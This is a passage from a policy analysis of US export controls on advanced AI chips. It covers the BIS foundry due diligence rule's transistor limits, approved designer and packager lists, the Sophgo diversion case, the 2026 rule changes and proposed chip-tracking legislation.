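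| Foundry | The foundry, if it packages the die outside Macau and the D:5 countries | That the finished package is below a transistor limit |
| Packager | An approved OSAT that packages the chip | The same as for the foundry |

A datasheet is enough for the designer route. Any other customer's description of its own chip no longer counts, however detailed it is.

None of these routes exempts a chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090.a. If Nvidia describes its best processor honestly, it confirms that the processor is controlled. To move such a chip through production, a company needs a licence or a licence exception. One BIS exception let private companies receive controlled chips for development, production or storage if neither they nor their parent companies were in Macau or a D:5 country. For 3A090.a chips, the January rule limited this exception to chips from approved or authorized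 designers.

### The transistor limits

A foundry or approved OSAT can state either that the finished package's aggregated approximated transistor count is below 30 billion, or that the package contains no HBM and its count is below a higher limit. The higher limit is 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later.

| Year of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
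|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit stated |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS probably meant the limit of 35 billion transistors to last through 2028, but the rule as written returns the limit to 30 billion for that year and then raises it to 40 billion.

The rule shows other signs of hasty drafting. Its original licence table applied the worldwide requirement to all of 3A090 except 3A090.a, the entry the rule was about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected the table in February 2025, but under one paragraph of the corrected text, foundries must still presume a chip is controlled if its transistor count is below 30 billion, although the preamble shows that BIS meant above.

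The law firm WSGR also described the rule differently from its published text. It told clients that a foundry had to attest to two facts, one of which was either a transistor count below 30 billion or the absence of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Under the published rule, a count below 30 billion is enough by itself.

### How to calculate the count

BIS defines the count in two steps:

Approximated transistor count of a die = transistor density of the process × area of the die

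Aggregated approximated transistor count = the sum of these counts for every advanced logic die in the package

The sum includes only advanced logic dies, meaning those the rule covers, so it leaves out memory and older logic dies. The result is an upper limit, as in BIS's 2023 guidance, and the foundry or OSAT can use the layout file in borderline cases.

The 2023 guidance let a foundry leave out other manufacturers' dies, but the 2025 definition includes every advanced logic die in the package, whoever made it.

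If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 200 mm² die made with it has an approximated transistor count of 20 billion.

| Package | Calculation | Can the packager vouch for it? |
|---|---|---|
| One die | 20 billion | Yes, with or without HBM |
| Two dies | 20 billion + 20 billion = 40 billion | No, in any year |

The package with two dies fails even in 2029 and without HBM, because its transistor count is exactly 40 billion and must be below that. The foundry ships identical dies in both cases, which differ only in the packager's plans. If the layout file showed that the designer had used only 70% of the available density, the two dies would have 28 billion transistors in total, and the packager could vouch for them.

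A die made on a process with 90 million transistors per square millimetre, such as TSMC's 7-nanometre process, reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors at about 333 mm². At 200 million per square millimetre, it reaches the limit at 150 mm². The limit therefore affects smaller dies as transistor density rises, which may be why BIS planned to raise it for chips without HBM.

Lin and Harithas object in their CSIS analysis that the rule reaches further than the industry expected. A foundry might be unable to export a chip well below the performance limits because no trusted company will vouch for it. BIS expected this to be uncommon, since designers in Taiwan and allied countries provide most of the foundries' revenue and can use the designer route. The rule mainly burdens designers elsewhere, especially those with large chips. For example, a Malaysian company with a harmless 400 mm² die may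 need a licence when a Taiwanese competitor does not.

### The approved lists

BIS began with 33 approved designers and 24 approved OSATs. The designers include the large US chip companies, such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and companies that design chips for their own products, such as Apple, Tesla and Boeing. MediaTek and Realtek are the only Taiwanese designers on the list.

The approved OSATs include contractors such as Amkor and Taiwan's ASE, and foundries that also package chips, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Because TSMC is on the list, it can vouch for a package even if another foundry made the die.

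BIS chose the first 24 OSATs from companies already working on advanced logic chips. BIS and other agencies then examined each company using open sources and government information. Later candidates must apply, describing their owners, any ties to governments or armed forces, the chips they expect to handle and how they keep records. They must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The original 24 apparently joined the list without applying, so it is unclear whether they all agreed to such reviews.

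No company can join either list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reasoned that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Wang and Kuo reported in *Taiwan OSAT gains from BIS whitelist fall short* that this restriction excluded JCET and Tongfu, two of China's main packagers.

The rule as issued still left Chinese designers a lawful way to have smaller chips made. They could not vouch for their own chips, but an approved OSAT could. Lin and Harithas advised them to switch to one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later reduced the routes open to designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

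Neither list seems to have changed in its first five months. TrendForce reported an updated list in February 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) shows the same 24 OSATs in mid-June and cites only the January rule. The bureau's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* (2025), from the same week, begins with the same designers, from AMD to Meta. It is unclear whether the bureau has added any companies since.

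### Authorized designers and the moving deadline

The rule would have disrupted many lawful businesses if only 33 designers could vouch for their chips. BIS therefore created a second category, authorized designers, which needed no prior vetting by the US government. To qualify, a designer had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent could be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the designer had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted, there is no list of authorized designers, so each foundry has to decide whether a customer qualifies.

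The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant this to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, an authorized designer would also have needed to apply for approved status, and its authorization would have ended 180 days after it applied. Less than a week before that date, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). BIS said that designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process their applications. It expected the extension to result in 20 more approved designers.

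The extension left the 180-day clause in place. A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 can remain authorized until late June 2027. But if the clause is read literally, a designer that applied in early 2026 and is still waiting for a decision would lose its status at the end of the year. Designers therefore have a reason to apply late, and an honest one can lose its status because BIS is slow.

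### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

The foundry completes a form of 21 yes-or-no questions about each authorized designer. The questions cover whether the company is genuine, whether it or its senior staff overlap with an organisation on a US screening list, who owns it, and whether the order makes sense. Typical warning signs are a missing website, an invalid address, a freight company as the final destination, or an order too large for the company's size. A "yes" is a red flag until the foundry has resolved it, but it does not disqualify the customer.

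Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form, the designer's contact details, and the names and quantities of the actual or presumed 3A090.a chips it sold to that designer. The first report was due by 31 May 2025. BIS gave this duty to foundries because only a few can make such chips, and those few have many customers. Foundries do not have to file these reports for approved designers.

It is unclear whether a chip must still be included in the report once the designer's datasheet has rebutted the presumption. If not, a front company that falsely described a powerful chip as a weak one would also keep the number of those chips out of the report.

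Lin and Harithas write that foundries bear the greatest compliance burden under the rule. BIS estimated that the rule would add 375 licence applications a year, along with 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. A foundry could fill in the form in that time but could hardly check a customer's ownership and corporate records, so the actual burden depends on how seriously foundries take the questions.

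Lin and Harithas also doubt that BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule together with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued at the same time to require licences for AI chips worldwide. Their examples mostly concern the Diffusion Rule's national quotas for finished chips. The foundry rule requires less tracking because foundries collect the information, but BIS still has to read the reports and follow up on suspicious ones.

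### The industry's objections

In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS for seven changes to the foundry provisions. Its most practical complaint was about the timing of the OSAT's statement, which a foundry needs before it can ship wafers to that OSAT if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The package does not exist at that point, so the OSAT can describe only what it plans to build. The association wanted BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSATs.

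The difficulty is real, but without the statement the foundry would have no evidence of how many dies will share a package. An approved OSAT must also rebut the presumption when it ships the finished packages, so dropping the earlier statement would only delay the check. BIS could instead accept a plan before the wafers ship and require a count of the finished packages afterwards.

The association also proposed exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, because they are unlikely to be useful for training AI. That is true of a single chip, but one package could hold six dies with 9.9 billion transistors each, or 59.4 billion in total. The association anticipated this and offered to exclude chips with HBM or connections between dies from the exemption. With that condition the exemption seems fairly safe, although a foundry might have to study the layout to apply it.

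Designers often share a wafer to make prototypes cheaply, with a few hundred dies for each design. The association argued that these dies carry little risk because each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer. But BIS is concerned about the number of transistors in the package, which is not fixed until someone assembles it.

The small quantities are a better reason for an exemption. The association suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. At two dies per processor, 600 dies would make at most 300 processors, while Huawei received millions of dies. BIS would also need an annual limit, because a customer could take part in many runs.

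Foundries make other test chips to check their own manufacturing processes and may send them to an OSAT for packaging. The association wanted these exempt too, provided they come back to the foundry. The request is reasonable because the foundry owns the chips throughout and can count them when they return.

The association did not want the limit to include "dummy" transistors, non-working ones that designers add so that manufacturing steps affect the whole die evenly. This objection matters only if a company counts transistors from the layout file, because BIS's instruction to count "both active and passive" transistors could be read as including dummies. If the company multiplies density by area instead, they make no difference to the result. Excluding them would be fairer, but someone would then have to verify which transistors are dummies.

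The association wanted every wholly owned subsidiary of an approved US company to share its approved status, wherever the subsidiary was. It argued that the parent is responsible for the subsidiary's compliance, and that foreign competitors would otherwise take the business. But the people who know what is in a package work at the plant, and if that plant is in China, they could face the same pressure that led BIS to exclude Chinese companies.

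The association also pointed out that a company that only tests chips can't validate a transistor count, even though BIS's eligibility criteria allow such companies on the OSAT list. The rule largely deals with this already, because an OSAT's statement counts only for chips it has packaged. Clearer wording would stop foundries from relying on a test-only company by mistake.

### Orders move from Chinese to Taiwanese packagers

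The trade press soon reported that the approved list was changing where Chinese designers had their chips packaged. Wang and Li reported in *Taiwan OSAT firms set to benefit from TSMC's enforcement of BIS whitelist* that TSMC was requiring these designers to use approved OSATs for chips below 16 nanometres and might suspend shipments to those that refused. TrendForce's *U.S. Whitelist Shake-up Spurs China’s Order Shift, Boosts Taiwan’s OSATs* (2025) cited a prediction by Taiwan's Commercial Times that ASE and other Taiwanese companies would benefit.

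In March, industry sources told Wang and Shen of a surge in orders from Chinese designers, which they expected to raise revenue from the second quarter (*Shifted Chinese orders to boost Taiwan OSAT revenue starting 2Q25*). But by August, Wang and Kuo were reporting that the gains had fallen short because the United States had granted Chinese companies exemptions.

The January rule contained one exemption, for items that BIS had made subject to a licence by individual notice and then exempted during the previous year. It isn't clear whether these were the exemptions Wang and Kuo meant. The early forecasts also came from an industry that expected to profit, so disappointing revenue does not show that few orders moved.

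Location matters more than revenue for preventing diversion. If a die is packaged in Taiwan, US officials have a better chance of inspecting the plant, and TSMC can press the packager for records. The rule's foundry route has a condition on where the plant is, but the packager route, which approved OSATs use, does not. Lin and Harithas still advised approved OSATs to move such work out of China, since TSMC was reportedly refusing to ship to plants there.

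### How the rule would have treated Sophgo's order

The rule would have stopped the Sophgo order if TSMC had followed it. Sophgo could not have vouched for its own chip because it is a Chinese company. Neither TSMC nor an approved OSAT could have vouched for it either, because a single 666 mm² die has an approximated transistor count of about 60 billion, twice the limit. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused.

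A closer estimate from the layout file would probably not have helped Sophgo. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a process of the same generation, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², or 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, Sophgo's die would have had about 44 billion transistors. That count is below the 50 billion in Red Flag 19, so the die might have passed the earlier check, but it is well above the new limit.

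TSMC could have reached this result without knowing anything about Huawei, the die's real performance or the packager's plans. The rule also covers BIS's example of two 40-billion-transistor dies in one package, because each die alone exceeds the new limit.

The rule is less certain to catch a powerful chip of moderate size. Each Ascend compute die has a TPP of about 6,250, or 9.4 per square millimetre. If performance shrank in proportion to area, a die half that size would have a TPP of about 3,100 and the same density, so 3A090.a would still cover it. Its approximated transistor count would be almost exactly 30 billion, and the count from the layout file would probably be lower. An approved OSAT could therefore truthfully vouch that a controlled chip was below the limit. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but that seems too optimistic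 for designs that use most of their area for arithmetic.

The OSAT's statement rebuts only the presumption. The chip's real performance still determines its classification, so the statement would not make that chip legal to export to China without a licence. But the foundry would again depend on the customer to disclose that performance, which was the weakness BIS had set out to remove.

### False ownership, false counts and later changes

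The designer route depends on knowing who the designer is. A Chinese buyer with a front company in an allied country might present it as an authorized designer and supply a false datasheet. BIS argued that companies in those countries are less likely to misdescribe their chips. This is probably true of established firms, but it may not be true of a company created for the purpose. The vetting form should expose a crude front, but a working design company with real staff and a concealed owner, which is closer to what Sophgo was alleged to be, would be harder to detect.

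A customer would find it difficult to deceive an honest packager about the number of dies, because the packager places them in the package itself, but easier to deceive it about what each die is. The packager can measure a die's area but may have to take the customer's word for the manufacturing process, especially if the die comes from a foundry that ignores US rules. If it mistakes an advanced die for an older one, it will leave that die out of the transistor total and sign a false statement in good faith. The foundry that made the other die in the package has no independent way to notice the error.

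Little in the rule would reveal a dishonest packager. The foundry can rely on an approved OSAT's statement of the transistor count, and the rule does not require anyone to compare the number of dies shipped with the number of packages made. BIS had introduced such a comparison for HBM the month before. Without one for logic dies, a packager could promise to put one die in each package but put two in some, or report working dies as defective and sell them.

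The large approved companies have strong reasons not to risk this. BIS can prosecute false statements and can remove a company from the list, which would make it lose business from many customers. Dishonesty by a few employees or at one plant is more plausible than a decision by management to cheat. An annual count of dies, packages and scrap would help detect such dishonesty.

The rule also does not cover what happens after the package leaves the OSAT. The presumption does not bind a later owner, and nobody has to confirm that the package still matches the OSAT's description. This gap matters less for processors than for memory, because logic dies would be difficult to remove from finished packages and reuse.

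The packages that Faraday allegedly shipped have a 16-nanometre logic die, which is new enough for the rule to apply, so someone would have had to vouch for it. But a cheap die of that generation would almost certainly have far fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the rule allows packages below that limit to contain HBM. As a Taiwanese designer, Faraday could probably also have vouched for the chip itself. Even if either statement had been true, a workshop in China could still have tried to remove the memory.

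## The dispute over whether the rule was in force, and its tightening in November 2026

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule required a foundry to treat a chip as a controlled AI chip unless a trusted company had vouched for it. But the worldwide licence requirement for such chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. From then until November 2026, it was unclear whether a foundry could send unpackaged AI dies to an unvetted designer outside China without a BIS licence.

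### How the presumption depended on another rule

US export rules treat classification and licensing separately. One provision places a product in an entry on the control list, and another sets out which destinations require a licence for products in that entry. The January 2025 presumption only places a chip in entry 3A090.a, so the exporter still has to check whether chips in that entry need a licence for the destination.

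Before 2025, an advanced chip needed an export license for countries that the United States restricts over national security (Country Group D:1), missile technology (D:4) or arms embargoes (D:5). It also needed one for any company, wherever located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. A Singaporean or Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could receive the same chip without a license.

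The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world. BIS published its foundry rule the next day, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes. The foundry rule relied on the new worldwide requirement instead of creating its own. This made sense at the time, because the older requirement would miss a customer such as a front company in Malaysia.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with it in full. It did not withdraw the foundry rule. It also left the Diffusion Rule in the printed regulations for another 18 months, so the worldwide requirement formally remained, although BIS had promised not to enforce it.

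Suppose an unvetted Malaysian company had ordered large AI dies from a Taiwanese foundry during this period and asked to receive them bare. The foundry could not have rebutted the presumption, because neither it nor an approved OSAT was packaging the dies. If the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, the foundry would have needed a licence and BIS would have seen the order. If the requirement did not apply, the foundry could have shipped the dies to Malaysia without telling anyone.

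If the Malaysian company secretly belonged to a Chinese group, the sale would have been illegal in either case. But without a licence application, only the foundry could have discovered this before the dies left.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS first addressed the confusion over finished chips in guidance issued on 31 May (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). It confirmed that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company itself was located elsewhere. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this requirement had been in force continuously since November 2023.

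Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that a gap in enforcement might have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell processors without licences. It also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. The article said the gap had lasted 18 months, but only a little over 12 had passed since the May 2025 announcement.

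BIS's earlier conduct supports the officials who denied that there was a gap. In a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS relaxed its policy on licences for sending chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but wrote that it was maintaining its presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. BIS would have had no reason to maintain that presumption if shipments to those companies did not require a licence.

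This reasoning does not settle the question for foundries. The headquarters requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and could remain in force without it, but no earlier rule imposed the worldwide requirement.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said within days that the guidance did not address front companies ordering custom chips from contract manufacturers such as TSMC. *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, wrote to BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler on 8 June. They asked BIS to directly address custom chip orders from overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. They wrote that controls a buyer could avoid in this way "offer no meaningful protection to American national security".

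The senators described a broader gap than the one that existed. An openly Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia already needed a licence because of its parent, and the presumption still classified its chips as 3A090.a. Neither control depended on the Diffusion Rule. The gap involved customers who hid a Chinese owner, or who were independent but planned to resell the dies to China.

### The FAQ of 17 June and its filename

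BIS published an FAQ about the guidance on 17 June and again did not address foundries. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), BIS uploaded the FAQ as "fdd-faqs-06-17-26", then renamed it "May-31-FAQ" without notice or explanation. FDD is a common abbreviation for Foundry Due Diligence.

The old filename suggests that someone at BIS had prepared, or at least planned, answers about the foundry rule. The filename alone would be weak evidence, since an official could have mislabelled the document and then corrected the mistake. But it fits a Politico headline from 23 June, cited by Warren, which reported that the Commerce Department had "nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". Warren asked BIS for every draft, which could show whether it had written answers for foundries and removed them.

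### Warren's and Moolenaar's accounts

In her letter to Kessler on 17 July, Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the foundry rule could work only if BIS enforced the licence requirement behind it. She wrote that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of that requirement by abandoning the Diffusion Rule, so foundries could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries.

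Kessler had testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee three days earlier. According to Warren, he said that a manufacturer would violate US controls by supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company, but did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. His statement was consistent with the headquarters requirement but did not answer her question. A foundry that supplies a front company breaks the law even if it was deceived, but BIS can prevent the sale only if it learns about the order beforehand.

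On 6 August, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, described the same dependency but drew a milder conclusion. He wrote that the May 2025 announcement had "created ambiguity" about whether foundries could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks in the foundry rule. To his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. Many in the industry seemed to have concluded that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries.

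Moolenaar's description fits the legal text better. BIS had not repealed the worldwide requirement, and an agency that promises not to enforce one rule does not necessarily give up a second rule that borrows from it. But Warren was right that the promise weakened the requirement in practice. Moolenaar himself warned that a company could use the ambiguity to defend itself in a future enforcement case.

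Both letters overstate the resemblance to the Sophgo case. Warren wrote that BIS had recreated the circumstances that let Huawei divert its dies, and Moolenaar wrote that exports of the kind now in doubt had enabled the diversion. But Sophgo was a Chinese company, so TSMC would have needed a licence for the large die even without the Diffusion Rule. To use the gap, Huawei would have needed a front outside China that concealed its ownership.

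There is little evidence of what foundries did. Moolenaar gave no source for his statement that they had complied, and asked in the same letter whether BIS had found any diversion caused by failures to follow the rule. Warren identified no diverted shipment either. TSMC had a strong reason to be careful because it was already under investigation over Sophgo and could not safely assume BIS would excuse another such order.

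Warren requested records that would help settle the matter. These were the quarterly reports and vetting forms that foundries had filed since May 2025, and all licence applications under the foundry rule. If a foundry kept filing reports and applying for licences after the announcement, it probably believed the rule was still in force. A sharp fall in applications would suggest the opposite, although it could also mean that fewer unvetted designers were placing orders.

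Warren set a deadline of 7 August, and Moolenaar asked for a staff briefing by 31 August. BIS is not known to have replied publicly to either letter.

Moolenaar proposed that BIS either issue guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement remained in effect for foundries, or formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and OSATs. The Diffusion Rule and the foundry safeguard both date from January 2025, and the Diffusion Rule came first. The House Select Committee on China's press release about his letter wrongly describes the safeguard as an older measure that BIS absorbed into the Diffusion Rule in 2024.

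### Which designers lost the packaging routes in November 2026

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule that took effect the same day. Most of the new rule restricts remote access to data centres, and BIS (2026) did not mention packaging in its press release. BIS disclosed that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS will therefore have to answer foundries' questions about a rule that other parts of the government wrote.

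The rule keeps the presumption for advanced logic chips but gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to rebut it. Previously, a designer outside the trusted categories could rely on an approved OSAT to confirm its chip's transistor count, or on the foundry if the foundry did the packaging. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out that BIS kept no list of approved foundries.

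These routes are now closed to many designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the affected companies as designers in destinations where advanced AI chips require a licence. Lee (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, lists these destinations as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, along with Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS added the five countries to the licence requirement because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

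A designer is affected if it is in one of these places or if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the test the same way. A company headquartered in one of these places therefore can't avoid the change by ordering through a subsidiary in Taiwan. The table applies this test, together with the conditions for designers that BIS set in 2025, to hypothetical companies that are not on the approved list.

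| Designer's headquarters | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Can the foundry or an approved OSAT vouch? | Can the designer vouch for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Taiwan | Yes | Yes, as an authorized designer |
| Taiwan | Singapore | No | Apparently yes, as an authorized designer |
| Singapore or Malaysia | Same country | No | Only if BIS approves it |
| Philippines | Philippines | Yes | Only if BIS approves it |
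| Philippines | China | No | No |
| China | China | No | No |

The change is most severe for Chinese designers. They can't become approved or authorized designers, so they relied on packagers and foundries to vouch for their smaller chips, and now have no way to rebut the presumption. If the rule works as Lee describes, a Chinese company needs a licence to receive even a modest network or car chip that a foundry makes for it at 16 nanometres or below. Individual exemptions like those Taiwan's trade press reported in 2025 could soften this, if BIS has kept them.

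A Singaporean or Malaysian designer can still apply to join the approved list, but it can't use the quicker status of authorized designer because neither country is in a qualifying country group. According to BIS, qualifying designers that apply for approval by 31 December 2026 may count as authorized for 180 days. A Singaporean applicant has no such interim status, so it needs a licence for each affected shipment until BIS decides.

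Lee says the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and splitting a design into dies below the transistor limit. BIS says more generally that the US government needs to oversee companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. The rule addresses the weakness Lee describes, because BIS can now examine who is behind an order whatever the size of the die. But it also applies to honest designers in the five countries, including those whose chips are far too small for AI.

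### One order under the old and new rules

Suppose an unvetted Singaporean company designs a network chip, and a Taiwanese foundry makes it as a die with an approximated transistor count of 20 billion. An approved OSAT in Taiwan packages the dies and ships them to Singapore. The table compares an honest order for one die per package with an order for two. The middle column shows the legal position if Warren was right that BIS had removed the worldwide requirement.

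| Product | January 2025 rule as written | Without the worldwide requirement | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die, 20 billion transistors | The OSAT vouches, so no licence is necessary | The OSAT vouches, so no licence is necessary | The OSAT can't vouch, so the shipment needs a licence |
| Two dies, 40 billion transistors | The OSAT can't vouch, so the shipment needs a licence | The OSAT can't vouch, but Singapore needs no licence | The OSAT can't vouch, so the shipment needs a licence |

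The November rule therefore closes the gap for the package with two dies, but it also requires a licence application for the harmless package. It also makes the OSAT's count irrelevant to this designer, because for companies in the listed countries BIS now relies on vetting the designer or reviewing each licence application.

The rule may also mean that BIS first sees the order later. Under the 2025 version, the foundry needed a licence even to transfer the wafers to another company in Taiwan, unless someone had rebutted the presumption. Taiwan is not among the destinations that now require a licence, so the transfer to the OSAT may not require one by itself. In that case, the first application would come just before the finished packages left for Singapore. BIS could still stop them, but the product would already be built, and a dishonest customer would know that it had to divert the chips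 before that shipment.

If the Singaporean company belonged to a US group, the exporter could ship the chip without a licence, even if the chip were still presumed to fall under 3A090.a. The new licence requirement for the five countries doesn't apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter files certain reports. BIS has published instructions for these reports and warns that they may change.

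The change could disrupt orders already in production. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains a conditional 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way, but advanced wafers take far longer than that to make. A designer that ordered in the summer under the old rule could have no one permitted to vouch for its chips when they are finished.

### Whether a worldwide licence requirement remains

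BIS adopted only half of Moolenaar's more comprehensive proposal. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but its summary of the new rule lists the worldwide licence requirement among the provisions being removed and mentions no separate worldwide requirement for foundries. Morrison Foerster likewise describes a return to the earlier requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the five countries added.

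Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The rule gives BIS jurisdiction over a chip but does not determine whether a shipment needs a licence, so its worldwide scope does not amount to a worldwide licence requirement.

The presumption therefore seems to restrict sales much less outside the listed countries. Suppose the Singaporean company moves to the Philippines, which is in none of the three D groups, and orders the package with two dies. The OSAT still can't vouch for 40 billion transistors, so the package still counts as 3A090.a. But selling a 3A090.a chip to an independent Philippine company apparently no longer requires a licence. If the company secretly has a Chinese parent, the sale is illegal, and the foundry again has to discover the parent itself.

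This is close to the loophole that Warren described, but it now follows from the text of the regulations rather than from a promise not to enforce them. A front company would have to operate from a country that BIS has not listed, and could lose access if BIS noticed. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting other officials, and BIS has threatened measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. These powers are useful once BIS has detected a pattern, but the Sophgo orders had produced millions of dies before anyone outside the supply chain knew about the orders.

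BIS also expects foreign foundries to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This goes further than checking where a customer is headquartered, and it could expose a front company with Chinese shareholders. But BIS describes the duty as part of complying with the new data centre restrictions, so it is less clear how far it binds a foundry whose customer orders dies without mentioning a data centre.

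### Consequences for packagers and the comment period

The change makes OSAT approval less valuable. Designers in Taiwan and allied countries can usually vouch for their own chips, and designers in the newly excluded countries can no longer use an OSAT's statement. Approval now mainly helps designers in countries in neither group, such as the Philippines, and allied designers that don't meet the conditions for authorized status. An approved OSAT can still assemble chips for other designers, but its approval no longer gives unvetted Singaporean or Chinese designers a reason to choose it.

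Lee reported fears in South Korea that the rule would hurt Samsung's foundry business and the country's packagers. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. According to Lee, small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the routes that BIS has narrowed. They might delay orders while they seek approval or a licence, or move to an older manufacturing process that the presumption does not cover.

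SETN's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看*, a Taiwanese news report of 18 November, reports that Taiwanese analysts expected the rule to add uncertainty to supply chain checks in the short term but have limited effect on Taiwan's chip industry. They expected TSMC and ASE to benefit from their compliance records. This is more plausible for TSMC, because BIS says that designers in Taiwan and allied countries provide most of the foundries' revenue. Packagers that took on Chinese designers' work in 2025 may have more to lose.

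Sending controlled dies to plants in the five countries now needs a licence unless an exception applies. This affects Malaysia's KESM and Brazil's HT Micron, which were both on the 2025 list of approved OSATs from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as well as the Malaysian factories of large packagers from other countries. BIS kept the exception that lets companies receive controlled chips for production, which should protect most work for approved designers such as Nvidia but does little for unvetted ones.

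Lawyers advised companies not to wait for BIS to clarify the rule. Morrison Foerster urged designers, foundries and OSATs to promptly assess how the rule affects their customer checks and contracts, and to consider raising concerns with the agency. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gave similar advice to chip manufacturers. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and can amend the rule afterwards, but foundries and packagers must follow it in the meantime.

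## Proposals for tracking, inspection and enforcement, and the Chinese packagers they do not reach

Under the November 2026 rule, a foundry still has to find out for itself whether a customer in an unlisted country has a concealed Chinese owner. Members of Congress and outside researchers have proposed ways to also check where chips are, how many exist and what is inside them. Most of these proposals respond to the smuggling of finished servers. During assembly, packaging and testing, they would have to deal with two other kinds of diversion: dies that a customer orders under a false description, and memory that leaves Taiwan or South Korea inside a weak processor.

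### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

The bill's main requirement has become looser over time. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 required every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before export. The committee's June 2026 version (House Rules Committee, 2026) instead required a mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted the product. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a location check was only one of about four options in the committee's March text, from which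 the Commerce Department would choose. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities.

These options differ greatly in strength. A legal attestation is a signed promise, which front companies already give. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes a March 2026 case in which the defendants allegedly signed false certificates that 750 servers were not for China. In another case that month, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues allegedly used dummy equipment to get through audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which give the owner time to prepare. Rehman wants random or very short-notice audits, as in nuclear inspections. The alleged use of dummy equipment suggests that this objection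 is right.

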